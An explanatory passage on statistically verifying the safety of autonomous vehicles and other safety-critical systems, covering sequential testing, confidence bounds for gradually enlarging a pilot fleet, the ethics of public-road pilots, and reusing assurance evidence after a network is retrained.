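which measures how much better the results fit a good failure probability $p_1$ than the target $T$. They accept the system when $R$ reaches 20. A system that misses its target has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, however long the test continues.

With $T=10^{-4}$ and $p_1=2\times10^{-5}$, the test ends after 37,400 demands if no failures occur, and each failure adds about 20,100 demands. A system with a failure probability of $p_1$ has a 47% chance of finishing after 37,400 demands, whereas the fixed test in the last row of the table takes 63,000. However, even a run without failures takes longer than the standard failure-free test, which needs 30,000 demands.

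The larger saving may come from ending tests of bad systems early. If the original detector fails twice in its first 2,000 tests, $R$ drops to 0.05. The detector would then need about 76,000 more tests without a failure to pass, so the developers would do better to fix it.

Choosing where to test can also reduce the number of tests needed. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes a method for choosing routes for test cars on public streets. The method met its stopping criterion after 100 deployments, compared with 564 for random routes, and exposed the public to less risk per deployment.

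### Starting with a small fleet

When the target is too strict to verify before release, a company can start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates. Suppose a hidden fault causes one serious accident per 1,000 vehicle-months, and the company takes a month to withdraw its vehicles after the first accident. In that month, a pilot fleet of 50 would have 0.05 further accidents on average, and a fleet of 10,000 would have ten.

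How fast can the fleet grow? Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, replace the lifetime target with a more modest claim, that there will probably be no accident over a limited period ahead. Let $P$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let $y$ be the chance that it would have survived its operation so far. The chance that it would also survive the next period, $k$ times as long, is then $y^{k+1}$. Given an accident-free record, the probability of an accident in the next period is

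$$\frac{(1-P)(y-y^{k+1})}{P+(1-P)y}.$$

Nobody knows $y$, so the assessor uses the value that makes this probability highest. For $P=0.92$ and $k=5$, that value is about 0.70, which gives a probability of 4.8%. An assessor who starts out 92% confident can therefore be 95% confident of no accidents over a next period up to five times as long as the record so far.

| Next period relative to the record so far | Initial confidence needed for 95% |
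|---|---|
| Equal | 82% |
| 3 times as long | 90% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

The period of confidence is measured in vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one example, five vehicles operate for two years without an accident, which is 120 vehicle-months and supports confidence in another 600. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, those 600 last ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

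Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned driving system has no dangerous faults. For road cars, Bishop and colleagues therefore start from 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most $10^{-8}$ per kilometre, which is close enough to zero for a short pilot. After one car has driven for a month without an accident, three cars can drive for another month with at most a 10% chance of an accident. This limit applies to each stage separately, so over many stages the total chance of an accident could approach 20%, the assessor's initial doubt that the rate is that low.

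Strigini (2025) applies similar reasoning to a system that comes with a proof of safety. If there is a 90% chance that the system's failure probability is $10^{-7}$ per mission and a 10% chance that it is $10^{-2}$, its average failure probability is about $10^{-3}$, almost entirely because of doubt about the proof. After 500 missions without a failure, the worst case consistent with that doubt falls to about $8\times10^{-5}$.

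The method cannot handle an accident, after which the calculated confidence collapses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how much more evidence can restore it when the assessor doesn't assume perfection. If the design goal is one error in 10,000 decisions, making up for a single error after a very long error-free record takes about 10,000 more correct decisions. The method also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, so an accident-free summer is little evidence of safety in winter.

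### The people who bear the risk

A pilot deployment on public roads puts at risk pedestrians who never agreed to take part and may gain nothing from it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, acknowledge that vehicles released too early could be more dangerous than human drivers. They also doubt that any combination of analysis, simulation and testing can settle before release whether the vehicles will be. They propose that a company first use the evidence it can practicably collect to show that it expects to meet its safety target, and then use data from operation to become more certain.

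One reply to the objection is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose a pilot of 100 cars covers 500,000 hours a year. At the death rate for human driving of $2\times10^{-7}$ per hour, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, or one if the cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. If the pilot allowed a full fleet to start a year earlier, and that fleet replaced a tenth of EU driving and halved the death rate for that tenth, the earlier start would save about 1,000 lives. This comparison assumes the cars will be safer, which is what the pilot is meant to test. The pilot may also put different people at risk from those it saves.

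These replies justify a small pilot better than a large one, and they don't justify skipping tests that endanger nobody. They are more convincing if someone other than the company decides when the pilot must stop.

### Evidence after an update

Developers often retrain a network while its pilot is still running. Koopman and Wagner expect it to be unaffordable to repeat full-scale road tests for every update. Much of the other evidence can survive, however:

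| Evidence | After retraining the network |
|---|---|
| Survey of operating conditions | Still valid if use hasn't changed |
| Brake tests and the simulator's model of the vehicle | Still valid |
| Labelled test images | Reusable if they did not influence the new version |
| Measured miss rates | Need new measurements |
| Proof that a monitor's code is correct | Still valid |
| Share of failures the monitor catches | Needs checking, because the failures may be different |
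| Accident-free miles | Count only in part |

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, examined how reliably software can decide which checks to repeat. A result is reusable if nothing it depends on has changed, but developers have to declare those dependencies and sometimes forget one. In 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects, reuse based on declared dependencies avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of changes it kept at least one result whose code or settings had changed. Automatically adding the code files that each step imports reduced this to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. The addition is worthwhile, although their analysis can miss some dependencies, such as data stored outside the project.

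Test images lose their value as evidence once developers use them to improve the network. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore calls for records that separate feedback used for improvement from evidence reserved for the final assessment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a better average can hide new failures on cases the old version handled correctly, and recommends keeping a set of such cases and rerunning them after every change.

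Developers can also run both versions on the same recorded demands. If the new version acts differently on a share $d$ of them, then

$$P_{\text{new}}\le P_{\text{old}}+d.$$

If the versions act identically on 300,000 representative demands, then $d$, the probability that they act differently on a demand, is below $10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence, and no images need labelling. If they differ on 0.5% of the demands, people need to examine only those 1,500 to find out how the failure probability has changed.

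Accident-free miles are harder to transfer from an old version to a new one. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets the target and 80% confident that the new one is no worse. Confidence that the new version meets the target could then be as low as 75%, because the 5% and 20% doubts could add up. If the assessor were 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the minimum would be 94%.

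*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) combines such beliefs with new tests using conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence that the car meets a target failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per scenario is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

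*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that an old software version's record can help surprisingly little in showing that a new version is safe. In one case, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor was 80% confident that the new one was safer, but the new version still needed a great deal of testing. At 99% confidence, there were cases in which it needed none. Spending money to show that an update does no harm, for example by comparing the two versions on recorded demands, may therefore save far more on road testing.

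Reuse also depends on what the company recorded. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to overconfident claims, even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. They describe logs that also contain the software version, the operating conditions and the inputs behind each decision. Keeping such logs from the start costs much less than reconstructing them after an update.
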